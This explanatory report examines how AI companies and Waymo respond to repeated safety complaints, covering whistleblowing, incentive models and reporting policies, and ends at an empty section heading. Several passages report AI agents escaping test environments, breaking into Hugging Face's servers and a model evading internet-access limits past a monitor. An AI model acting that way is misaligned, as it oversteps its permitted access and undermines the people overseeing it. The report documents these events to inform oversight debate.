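# How AI Companies Respond to Repeated Safety Complaints from Staff and the Public

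## What counts as a safety complaint, and the replies open to an organisation

Companies that build AI systems receive safety complaints from their own staff, users, bystanders, outside researchers and regulators. They often respond with a limited change, and another complaint follows. This happened in Austin, Texas, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. In autumn 2025 the city's school district complained that Waymo's cars were illegally passing stopped school buses. Waymo found a software fault that could make a car slow or stop for a bus and then carry on, and it updated the software on 17 November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). After another incident on 1 December, the district said the changes "did not resolve the issue or our concerns", according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving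 cars*. The district had also asked Waymo to stop running near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until its cars could obey the law. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo refused. On 10 December Waymo did notify the federal road safety regulator of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, including one on 12 January, and it repeated its request, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

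A *safety complaint* is a report or accusation that an AI product, or the way a company builds or tests it, causes or risks harm. *Successive complaints*, which Waymo faced, are complaints to or about one organisation where later ones come after it has answered, or failed to answer, earlier ones. A *concession* is any change that an organisation makes or promises in response to a complaint or demand. A *partial concession* leaves a substantial part of the reported hazard, or of the demand, unanswered. A *full remedy* has been checked and found to remove all or nearly all of the hazard. A *follow-on demand*, such as the district's January request, comes after a concession, from the same complainants or from others. Waymo's recall was a partial concession relative to what the district had asked for, however well the new software worked, because the cars kept running during school hours.

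### Who complains, and what they know

Employees can see hazards that nobody outside the company can. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that some OpenAI staff began to raise security concerns before the end of 2022, according to five people familiar with the matter. One worry was that anybody with access to the company's code could see technical details of many of its projects. Staff took these concerns to senior leaders and the board. Both are examples of an *internal channel*, a route inside the organisation for reporting a concern, such as a manager, hotline, committee or board member.

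*Whistleblowing* is the disclosure of suspected wrongdoing or danger by a current or former insider to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organisation. A warning to the board can therefore be whistleblowing, and so can a letter to a regulator. An engineer who reports a routine software bug is making only a staff report. A whistleblower can prompt a regulator or the public to act, but risks *retaliation*, which is harm to a person's job, pay or reputation because they raised a concern.

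*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) is an open letter of 4 June 2024 from thirteen current and former employees of AI companies. Eleven were from OpenAI, and six signed anonymously. The signatories argued that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their protective measures work, but have only weak duties to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements left staff free to raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to address them. They also considered ordinary whistleblower law insufficient because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

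They asked AI companies for four commitments:

- to make and enforce no agreement that forbids risk-related criticism, and not to punish such criticism by holding back vested economic benefits;
- to provide a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets;
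- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should try it before disclosing their concerns publicly. A company could therefore weaken the case for public disclosure by building a channel that works.

Users and bystanders know the harm but usually know little about its cause. Austin's school district could say when a car had passed a bus, but Waymo had to find the fault in the software. Users and bystanders can publicise the harm, go to a regulator, and stop using the product if they use it.

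Outside researchers can show that a flaw recurs by testing a product methodically, but they need the company's permission to test unreleased systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped from a testing ground and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development. The agents were seeking information they needed for a task, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that OpenAI let staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from another research group work at its offices for six days, after which METR published a report based on its access.

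Journalists can combine what many insiders say separately without naming them. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources. But readers of such reports cannot judge who is speaking, and a company may find it hard to trace a general fear to a particular test or decision.

A regulator's question counts as a safety complaint when a suspected hazard prompted it. Regulators may start with less knowledge than any employee, but they can open a formal inquiry, as federal road safety officials did into Waymo on 17 October 2025.

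The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), argued that people who see an organisation getting worse can leave (exit) or stay and try to improve it by complaining (voice). Exit shows only that something is wrong, while voice also gives the reason. Hirschman expected people to complain less where leaving is easy, and loyalty to make them more likely to stay and speak up. Employment complicates this, since managers may treat complaints as disloyalty and so teach loyal staff to keep quiet. Exit and voice can also work together. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote publicly that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", as Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him without resigning,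 according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that criticism moves these companies partly because they fear losing staff and failing to hire new ones. He is campaigning for more such criticism, so he is not neutral, but it is plausible that companies take complaints more seriously when they fear people will leave. Some complainants can't make that threat because they have no relationship with the company to end, such as a child boarding a school bus who is not a Waymo customer.

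### Eight possible replies

An organisation can stay silent, deny the complaint, act against the complainant, explain itself, set up a new procedure or committee, change part of the product, fully fix the hazard, or withdraw the product. It often does several of these at once.

*Silence* may last a day or several years. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately answered questions about Coxon's resignation, Huamani reported, although Anthropic spoke to another outlet. OpenAI staff who warned about security got a hearing but waited longer for action, and some came away convinced that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. A senior executive did not move a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work until August 2026, according to one person who spoke to The Indian Express. OpenAI says that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show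 its security programme is working.

Waymo's first answer to the request for a halt was partly a *denial*. It said in December 2025 that its recent fixes were sufficient and that its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers did. According to School Bus Fleet, the district reported thousands of violations that school year, and officials attributed the vast majority to human drivers. Austin has far more human drivers than robotaxis, however, so raw counts are not enough to show which handle school buses better.

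OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026. This may have been *action against the complainant*, though the company told the Associated Press and others that safety concerns had nothing to do with it. Such action is retaliation only if the complaint was the reason for it, and outsiders can seldom establish that from the dismissal alone.

Anthropic answered Coxon with an *explanation*. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, the company said that it had always acknowledged the dangers of AI, pointed to research into how models reach their decisions, and argued that developers need legally enforceable ways to coordinate. This was close to Coxon's own proposal. An explanation doesn't reduce the hazard, but it can show both parties what they still disagree about.

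A *new procedure or committee* changes who looks at the hazard. OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee in 2024 after prominent safety staff left, and filled many of its seats with existing board members. VentureBeat noted that the company announced the committee alongside the start of training for its latest frontier model. How much such a committee matters depends largely on whether it can stop a release or only advise.

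In January 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI made a *partial change to the product*. Users of its chatbot Grok had been making sexualised images of real women and children without consent. Fortune (2026) reported that, after widespread condemnation, xAI restricted image generation to paying subscribers. The restriction covered only requests made by tagging Grok in a post on the social network X. CNN (2026) found that Grok's image tools stayed free through an editing button on X and through Grok's own website and app.

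On 14 January X announced measures to stop Grok from undressing images of real people at all, according to *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026). The measures were aimed at the hazard itself, but an announcement becomes a *full remedy* only when somebody tests the product and finds the hazard gone. OpenAI's removal of the "Sky" voice in 2024 is a clearer example, though the complaint was not really about safety. The voice could be mistaken for the actor Scarlett Johansson's. Removing it eliminated the cause of the complaint, and any user could confirm that it was gone.

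The last reply is *withdrawal*. OpenAI scrapped the planned launch of its model GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026, citing safety concerns, The Free Press Journal reported. Withdrawal protects the public from a product but can leave a hazard inside the company that built it. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills when asked about the company's unreleased models.

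### Four kinds of follow-on demand

A further demand after a concession can have four different origins. Most of them do not support the conclusion, which a manager may draw, that the concession encouraged the demand.

1. *Unfixed hazard*: the concession never removed the hazard, so people ask again.
2. *Failed fix*: the organisation made a change that was meant to remove the hazard, and the change failed or lapsed.
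3. *New hazard*: a different hazard appeared, and people complain about that.
4. *Escalation*: the complainants got what they had asked for and asked for more.

Grok's subscriber limit led to complaints about an unfixed hazard. Experts, regulators and victims immediately said the limit was no solution, and they were right that most of the routes to the images remained open. Waymo's case looks like a failed fix, with another incident on 25 March 2026 added to the federal investigation, according to Talk 1370. That label is provisional because the NTSB was still determining the probable cause of the January incidents. If they had a different cause from the November software fault, the district was complaining about a new hazard that resembled the old one. OpenAI is a clearer case of a new hazard, since staff complained in 2024 about confidentiality agreements and in 2026 about systems that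 escaped their tests.

To tell whether a concession led to a demand, we need to ask whether people would have made the demand anyway. When a hazard is left unfixed, they plainly would have. Had xAI changed nothing on 9 January, its critics would have demanded at least as much. If a fix fails and cars keep passing school buses, a school district has reason enough to complain again. A new hazard is likewise enough to explain a new complaint. A concession may have emboldened people in any of these cases, but nobody can tell, because the hazard alone explains the complaint. Escalation is the only kind of repeated complaint without this explanation, because the complainants already have what they asked for. The concession is then the most likely reason their demand changed, perhaps because it taught them that pressure works. They have learned about the organisation's *receptivity*, which is how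 readily it has accepted earlier demands, as outsiders can observe it.

Clear cases of escalation are hard to find. According to Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency*, OpenAI said it had reversed a policy that critics saw as a barrier to transparency before the *Right to Warn* signatories published their four requests. Although this resembles a concession followed by a larger demand, the signatories addressed every advanced AI company, one reversal could not have met all four requests, and they may have wanted all four from the start. Calling the letter an escalation would require some record of what they would have settled for before OpenAI reversed the policy.

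### From the 2024 letter to November 2026

The June 2024 letter was about the right to speak, but staff demands have since moved towards the pace of AI development. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that one researcher left Anthropic and another left OpenAI within days of each other in February 2026, and that the OpenAI researcher cited ethical concerns. The Hugging Face break-in followed in July. OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had got out of test environments and into real computer systems, and both paused some evaluations while they added safeguards.

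Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that by 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed a letter asking the US government for tools to slow AI down if necessary. More than 1,300 had signed by early September. Partly in response, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated the summer's incidents, although both were also said to be working on more powerful models, according to Fortune (2026). Coxon resigned on 8 September. Later that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. By 9 October OpenAI had committed to *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access to its models, records and staff. Its statement is reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers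 after 'significant breach of trust'*.

On 24 November Mills reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed that their most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. According to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*, Amodei announced six days later that Anthropic would delay its next system's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. The delay was a partial concession to the staff who wanted training to stop. Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said that it could grow longer if safety work fell short.

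## Why organisations answer late or only in part

A company that delays a launch to fix a hazard takes a loss immediately. If it leaves the hazard alone, the loss may come years later, or never, or may fall on people outside the company. This makes a late or partial answer tempting even to managers who take a complaint seriously. Rivals, courts, investors, employees and regulators can each strengthen or weaken that temptation.

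### What the company stands to lose

Competition makes delay more damaging for a company. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Reuters quoted him in a November 2026 investigation of OpenAI's security, which NDTV carried. A company that pauses for two months while its rivals carry on may lose customers and its lead. It would lose much less if its rivals paused too, as in the industry-wide slowdown Amodei proposed. Competition therefore gives companies a reason to stay silent when a fix would delay the launch, and to make a partial change when some of the fix can be ready in time. They have a reason to fix the problem fully mainly when the hazard could wreck the launch itself.

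Legal liability can encourage a company either to fix a hazard or to stay silent about it. A company that expects to pay for any damage has a reason to remove the hazard entirely. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, opposed Amodei's slowdown and pointed to the civil and criminal liability that companies may face for rogue AI agents, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. But a company also has a reason not to reply to a complaint, because a written reply can later prove that it knew about the hazard. Managers may also fear that a repair will look like an admission of fault, although American courts generally do not accept later repairs as proof of fault. *See no evil, hear no evil, speak no evil* (Homburg and Fürst, 2007) cites research suggesting that many firms compensate customers only when the law obliges them to.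 On balance, liability encourages companies to fully fix hazards that a court could easily trace to them and to stay silent about the rest.

OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to sell shares to the public. Reuters noted that extra security could slow their work and possibly complicate those plans, but gave no instance of either company holding back a fix for that reason. Bad news before a share offering can lower the price, which gives a company reason to stay silent or make a small change it can announce. But a company that hides a serious hazard from buyers risks lawsuits when they find out, so an approaching sale can also lead it to disclose old problems. Investors who plan to keep their shares for years have more reason to want a full remedy than those who plan to sell quickly.

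Companies that need to hire and keep researchers usually have a reason to act on safety complaints. If, as Wiblin argues, they fear losing staff over safety, they need to make at least a visible change. They need a full remedy if many employees understand the hazard well enough to notice what is missing. But some remedies make the job less attractive. Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture, partly to attract employees, and that some OpenAI staff increasingly worry about that openness. Restricting access to the code would address their complaint but annoy colleagues who value free access. Restricting only the most sensitive projects would address part of the complaint and annoy fewer people.

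Companies that fear regulation tend to make quick, public changes, often partial ones, because they can then argue that a new law is unnecessary. They can also try to shape the law. Wiblin describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated privately in 2026. Under the draft, the federal government could halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary took a detailed case to a single court in Washington. Any order would lapse after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. The draft would also have stopped states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans or report incidents.

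After heavy criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state law. When Wiblin wrote, the company seemed to be offering to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but not halt training. This was a partial concession on who could force a company to stop. Wiblin opposes the draft, though he accepts that Anthropic had reason not to want a hostile federal administration to have broad powers over it. Regulation makes a full remedy more likely only when the regulator can check the result and stop the product if the hazard remains.

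### A manager who bears only part of the loss

A company can also answer a complaint badly by its own standards, because the person who decides has different interests from the company as a whole. Suppose a complaint arrives shortly before a launch, and a delay to fix the hazard would cost the company 10. If the company ignores the complaint, there is a 10% chance that the hazard comes to light and costs it 200. The expected loss from ignoring the complaint is 20 (10% of 200), twice the cost of the delay, so the company should delay.

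Now suppose the decision belongs to a manager whose bonus and reputation depend on the launch date. She would bear the full loss of 10 from a delay, but only a fifth of the later loss of 200, or 40, because by then she may have changed jobs and others would share the blame. A 10% chance of losing 40 gives her an expected loss of 4, which is less than 10, so she launches on time.

She would decide differently if she bore more of the loss or if exposure became more likely. The table shows the expected loss from ignoring the complaint, for comparison with the loss of 10 from a delay.

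| Chance of exposure | Company | Manager who bears one fifth | Manager who bears three fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 4 | 12 |
| 20% | 40 | 8 | 24 |
| 30% | 60 | 12 | 36 |

If the chance of exposure is 10%, the manager delays once she bears more than half of the loss. If her share stays at a fifth, she delays only when the chance of exposure exceeds 25%. The company should delay whenever that chance exceeds 5%, so between 5% and 25% her interest conflicts with the company's.

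The conflict arises because the manager's share of the delay differs from her share of the loss. If she bore a fifth of both, she would compare 2 for the delay with 4 for the loss, and would delay. A company can narrow the gap by judging managers less on launch dates, or by holding back part of their bonuses until later losses have had time to appear. Whistleblowers, journalists and embedded evaluators raise the chance of exposure, which changes the manager's decision even if her pay stays the same.

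The manager may prefer a partial fix to either ignoring the complaint or accepting a delay. Suppose a software patch means a loss of 1 for both her and the company, and halves the chance of exposure to 5%. She expects to lose 1 for the patch and 2 from the remaining hazard. Her total of 3 is better than the 4 she expects to lose by ignoring the complaint, and much better than her loss from a delay. The company expects to lose 11, made up of 1 for the patch and 10 from the remaining hazard, which is slightly worse than a delay that removes the hazard. The patch leaves half the danger in place, but the manager can truthfully tell the complainants that she acted.

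A company can bear only part of the harm its decisions cause the public, just as a manager can bear only part of the harm their decisions cause the company. If a hazard could do 2,000 worth of damage and the company would have to pay for only 200 of it, a decision that makes sense for the company may be bad for everyone else.

### How bad news gets lost

The manager in the example at least knows about the complaint. In many organisations, the people who could act never hear of a problem, or hear a softened version, because employees hold back. Researchers call this *organisational silence*. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, by Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, quotes a man working in information systems who raised a concern about some policies. He was "told to shut up" and told that he was becoming a troublemaker. He could not risk his job, so he let the matter drop and became, in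 his words, a "yes man".

Most of the 40 employees in one study had concerns that they had not raised with their supervisors, according to a Harvard Business Review summary in NYU Stern's *Research in the News*. The third most common reason for staying silent was the belief that speaking up would make no difference. The study is too small, and its range of concerns, from workflow to ethics, too broad to show how often staff keep quiet about danger. But it does show that people may stay silent without any threat because they expect nothing to happen. A company that leaves one complaint unanswered may therefore not hear about later concerns.

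*Antecedents and consequences of organisational silence*, an exploratory study, found that supervisors' and top managers' attitudes to silence predicted whether employees kept quiet, as did employees' opportunities to communicate. This is a correlation, so quiet staff may also lead managers to think silence is normal. A written reporting policy is unlikely to help much if employees can see that their supervisor doesn't want to hear concerns.

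Giving complaints to a special department does not guarantee that senior managers hear about them. Fornell (1981) noted that the typical consumer affairs department stood outside its company's decision-making and had little influence over product quality or pricing. Fornell and Westbrook (1984) described a "vicious circle" of consumer complaints. According to Homburg and Fürst's summary, they found that complaint managers became more reluctant to pass on complaint data as the relative number of complaints rose. Fornell and Westbrook attributed this partly to the low standing of people who bring bad news. Senior managers then learn less as complaints increase, so the causes remain and customers complain again. A company in this position could understand a safety problem less well after many complaints than it did at the start.

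Christian Homburg and Andreas Fürst studied the whole path of a complaint through a company. They identified seven kinds of defensive behaviour:

- offering no convenient way to complain;
- treating complainants with hostility;
- failing to pass complaints to the managers who handle them, or distorting them on the way;
- doing the same with complaints that should reach senior managers;
- replying late, inadequately or not at all;
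- failing to look for the causes;
- leaving complaints out of decisions.

They then surveyed the managers responsible for complaints at firms with at least 200 employees and $50 million in annual revenue. Of the 1,707 managers they approached, 379 returned usable questionnaires, and 110 of these agreed to provide the names of recent complainants. The researchers interviewed five complainants from each of the 110 firms by telephone, so they had accounts from both managers and complainants.

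Firms whose leadership and training supported good complaint handling behaved much less defensively. The link was −0.69, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. A culture that put customers first was also linked to less defensive behaviour, but more weakly (−0.17). Complainants were less satisfied with firms that behaved more defensively (−0.35) and less likely to think these firms were trying to prevent the problem from happening again (−0.34).

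The link between defensiveness and customers' opinions is the more convincing result, because managers described the defensiveness and customers gave the opinions. But it is modest, explaining about 12% of the variation in each opinion, and the managers chose which customers to name. The customers also judged whether the firm seemed to be improving, which doesn't show whether it had removed any hazard. The same managers described both their firm's leadership and its defensiveness, so their general opinion of the firm may have inflated the link of −0.69 between the two. Still, the leadership Homburg and Fürst measured included judging staff on customer-focused goals, which fits the manager's example, where rewards tied to the launch date led to the wrong decision.

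Senior people may also understand a report of serious trouble and still continue as before. Researchers who study failing software projects call this the *deaf effect*. One likely reason is *escalation of commitment*, the tendency of people responsible for a wrong decision to become more attached to it. Homburg and Fürst use the same idea to explain why executives leave complaints out of their decisions. Repeated complaints can become harder to accept, because a manager who accepts a third warning after rejecting two must admit that the original decision and both rejections were mistakes.

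### OpenAI's security warnings

OpenAI staff began taking security complaints to senior leaders before the end of 2022. In 2023 the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo entitled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He feared that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. Later that year an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model, and Aschenbrenner shared the memo with some board members. OpenAI said the intruder had reached only chat channels open to the whole company.

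Three people also told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including its sandboxes, the closed-off environments where researchers test new models. Employees often modified the tools, and nobody consistently checked the changes for weaknesses.

The deaf effect and competition with rivals are better explanations for the slow response than lost messages, which cannot explain it if leaders and board members heard the warnings. The timing also fits the manager's example, because OpenAI could no longer treat the danger as remote once outsiders had found a way in. OpenAI reportedly moved engineers to security work only in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face break-in. Also in July, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI had got into several employees' ChatGPT accounts and OpenAI's main store of code.

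A more charitable explanation is that a weakness that was tolerable in 2022 could have become urgent by 2026. The code store's size and complexity may once have deterred some attackers, but AI agents can now search through that much material. If so, OpenAI was right to spend more on the problem later. The company also acted in the meantime. A new chief information security officer joined in October 2024, and OpenAI says that it has restricted access to sensitive work and now reviews its internal tools regularly. It also says that the main store does not contain the numerical values that determine how a model behaves, and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls.

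OpenAI therefore seems to have made a series of partial changes rather than ignored its staff. It is harder to judge whether they came too late, because Reuters' sources are anonymous and no public record matches each warning to a decision. After Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI announced plans for its "next internal security sprint". This may be another case of exposure leading to action, although the company could have already planned the work.

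### David Robinson's account of launch pace

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, thought the speed of work was itself a hazard. He resigned after three and a half years at the company and explained why in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, in an essay titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it assesses dangerous capabilities, and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*.

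Robinson criticised *iterative deployment*, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. Because the company expects to discover some problems after release and fix them then, a partial change is the normal answer to a complaint, even when nobody hides or ignores bad news. Robinson accepted that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but argued that failures were becoming more dangerous as the technology improved. Business Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company now needed "something much closer to perfection the first time".

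One of his examples was a fix that failed. After the Hugging Face break-in, already a serious failure of control at OpenAI, a model in training got around the company's limits on internet access. The monitoring system should have shut the model down automatically but only alerted staff, according to Infobae's *Líder de seguridad de OpenAI renuncia y critica la cultura* (2026).

Robinson said he could have stayed and fought for changes to staffing and culture, but he and his colleagues were so busy developing and testing systems that they had very little time for anything so large, according to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*. He concluded that AI companies also need outside incentives. His account adds a cause of delay that the studies of silence leave out. Even when employees feel free to speak and managers agree with them, work on the next launch may take up the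 time needed to fix the problem fully.

This is one former employee's account, though he was well placed to see how launches worked. He had hired a public relations firm to handle the attention, and said that the decision to speak out was entirely his own. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* reports OpenAI's reply that it pauses training or holds back models "when we need to slow down", and that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and its real-time monitoring. OpenAI's record gives both sides some support. It paused training after its agents had escaped, which is the reactive pattern that Robinson described. But it scrapped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it, so it does not always put launch dates first.

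Robinson wanted AI companies to adopt the backup safeguards and slow, careful planning used in industries such as nuclear power. As Tom's Hardware points out, nuclear engineers and aviation experts also worked partly by trial and error, learning many of their lessons from disasters. AI companies can copy backup systems and shutdown drills without repeating those accidents, but no other industry can teach them how advanced models will behave when nobody is watching. Robinson said that gaining this understanding would take new science and should come before much more capable systems.

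### When a late or partial answer is reasonable

Many complaints are mistaken, and a company that acted on all of them would waste money and withhold useful products. Customers misdiagnose faults, and some invent them to get a refund. Employees see only part of a project and may not know that another team has dealt with the problem. Even when a warning is correct, the remedy can cost more than the harm. Cases such as OpenAI's also make warnings seem right more often than they are, since journalists have little reason to write about the ones that turned out to be wrong.

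Using the figures from the manager's example, suppose that each delay costs 10 and a company receives 40 complaints, only one of which is sound. Delaying for every complaint would cost 400, while ignoring them all would cost 200. If the company can investigate each complaint for 1, it would spend 40 on investigations and 10 on the one necessary delay, a total of 50. The company therefore has good reason to investigate complaints even when most are false, though it need not grant every demand. A manager who dismisses complaints without checking them also can't know how many are false.

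A company cannot always investigate a complaint easily and reliably. It can test whether a car stops for a school bus, but it is much harder to test whether a model it has not yet trained would escape human control, and experts may still disagree after months of work. While they do, a temporary measure can be sensible, especially if the company can easily reverse it. Anthropic's six-week delay may be such a measure. If so, the company should be able to say what it hopes to learn in that time and which results would make it wait longer.

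## Receiving safety reports from staff

A company can't investigate safety concerns that staff don't report. Suppose an engineer at an AI company finds that a safeguard sometimes fails, and her manager, who has a launch in three weeks, tells her not to worry. A working internal channel lets her report the problem to someone else, whether she is an employee, a contractor or someone who recently left. She can stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions. Someone confirms within days that they have received her report. An investigator with no stake in the launch then examines it, with a deadline and help from people who understand the technology. The engineer learns what the investigator found and what the company will do. If she disagrees with the outcome, she can go to the board.

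An employee who reports a safety concern and gets no acknowledgement can't tell a slow investigation from a lost report. Without an independent investigator, the manager who wants to launch may judge his own decision. Without a deadline, the launch may happen before the investigation is finished. And if the employee never hears the outcome, she and her colleagues may keep the next concern to themselves.

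### OpenAI's policy, step by step

In its Raising Concerns Policy, dated 12 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) separates misconduct from AI safety concerns and makes firmer promises to staff who report misconduct. *Misconduct* means breaking the law or company policy, and includes fraud, harassment and intentional violations of AI safety rules. An *AI safety concern* is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. A weak safeguard or a gap in pre-launch testing would count.

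| Step | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous reporting | Yes | Yes |
| Acknowledgement | Within 2 business days, as an aim | No time given |
| Who looks into it | Usually an investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | The Compliance team with subject experts; no conflict check mentioned |
| Deadline | An update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | None |
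| Feedback | The outcome, within privacy and legal limits | Notice that the review has ended, and the outcome "to the extent appropriate" |
| Board | Compliance or others may notify the Audit Committee | Compliance may escalate to the Safety and Security Committee |

Anyone who works for OpenAI, including interns and contractors, can make a report under its policy. The policy protects former employees only where European Union law requires it. OpenAI therefore does not promise that an engineer who resigns in San Francisco over a hazard can still use the reporting channel.

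OpenAI's provision for anonymity is stronger. Staff can report by voice or in writing through a hotline called the Integrity Line. OpenAI says that it cannot see the technical data that would identify them, and that it can ask follow-up questions without learning who they are.

The review of safety concerns is the weakest part. Compliance asks whether the right people made, or are making, the decision with enough information. If so, it may conclude that this is a business or policy decision and end its review. OpenAI states that the process is "not considered a formal investigation". In the engineer's case, Compliance could find that the head of product knew about the faulty safeguard and chose to launch anyway. It could then close her report without anybody testing the safeguard.

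This design is defensible because many safety questions are matters of judgement, and a compliance team is poorly placed to overrule researchers. A review of this kind also helps when a warning hasn't reached senior people. But it doesn't help when they have heard the warning and carried on, as seems to have happened with OpenAI's security warnings.

California requires developers of the most advanced models to run an anonymous channel for reports of catastrophic danger, and to give the reporting employee monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. The policy's section on safety concerns does not mention these updates, so covered employees who relied on it would not know they had a legal right to them.

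An employee who disagrees with the outcome has no right of appeal, and only Compliance decides whether a safety concern goes to the board. The employee can go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency or Congress without telling OpenAI first. But OpenAI lists leaks to the media as misconduct, so staff can use the same hotline to report a hazard and to report a colleague who told a newspaper about it. In a statement published with the policy, OpenAI (2026) said that staff still may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

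The channel meets only part of what the *Right to Warn* signatories requested. OpenAI lets staff go to regulators, but gives them no direct route to the board or to an independent organisation. Staff must also feel safe enough to use the channel. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 warned that their firing was having a chilling effect on former colleagues.

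### What other companies publish

For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, used evidence available by 3 June. It scored nine companies from 0 to 10 on 29 aspects of whistleblowing policy. The table gives the scores for five of them.

| Company | What the public can read | Overall | Investigations | AI safety provisions |
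|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its safety framework | 5.7 | 3 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's general code of conduct | 5.6 | 5 | 9 |
| OpenAI | A full policy | 5.4 | 6 | 6 |
| Meta | A code of conduct and a harassment policy | 4.7 | 2 | 8 |
| xAI | No policy | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Google scores close to the top without publishing a dedicated policy because the institute also gave credit for answers to a private survey, which outsiders can't check against the internal documents. The institute also gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy describes exactly that. Correcting that score would probably put OpenAI level with or above Anthropic and Google, so the order of the top three means little.

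Anthropic's policy is narrower than OpenAI's. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's framework for managing catastrophic risks, and leaves other misconduct to policies that the company had not published, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, supports insiders who want to raise concerns. Staff can report anonymously through software from the hotline company NAVEX. At the time, reports went to Jared Kaplan, who was responsible for the scaling policy, and reports about Kaplan went to Anthropic's president. Kaplan understood the subject, but as a co-founder of the company he had a stake in the result. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 0 for acknowledging reports within seven days and 0 for giving feedback within three months.

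Meta's code of conduct refers to a whistleblower policy that the public can't access. The company told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a process for confidential or anonymous reports of catastrophic risks and breaches of its AI safety framework. In a survey used for the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI said it had a policy but kept it private. xAI has also said that its employees may report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies.

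The institute names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as companies that publish yearly whistleblowing statistics. Unlike a policy, these statistics can show whether staff use a reporting channel and what happens when they do. All nine AI companies in the index, which does not include Microsoft, scored 0 for measuring how well their channels work.

Independent scrutiny is scarce elsewhere in these companies too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the published safety frameworks of twelve companies. Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. The researchers scored written commitments, so a company might have auditors whom its framework doesn't mention. But an employee deciding whether to trust the process may have little other evidence.

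### The dispute over OpenAI's leaving agreements

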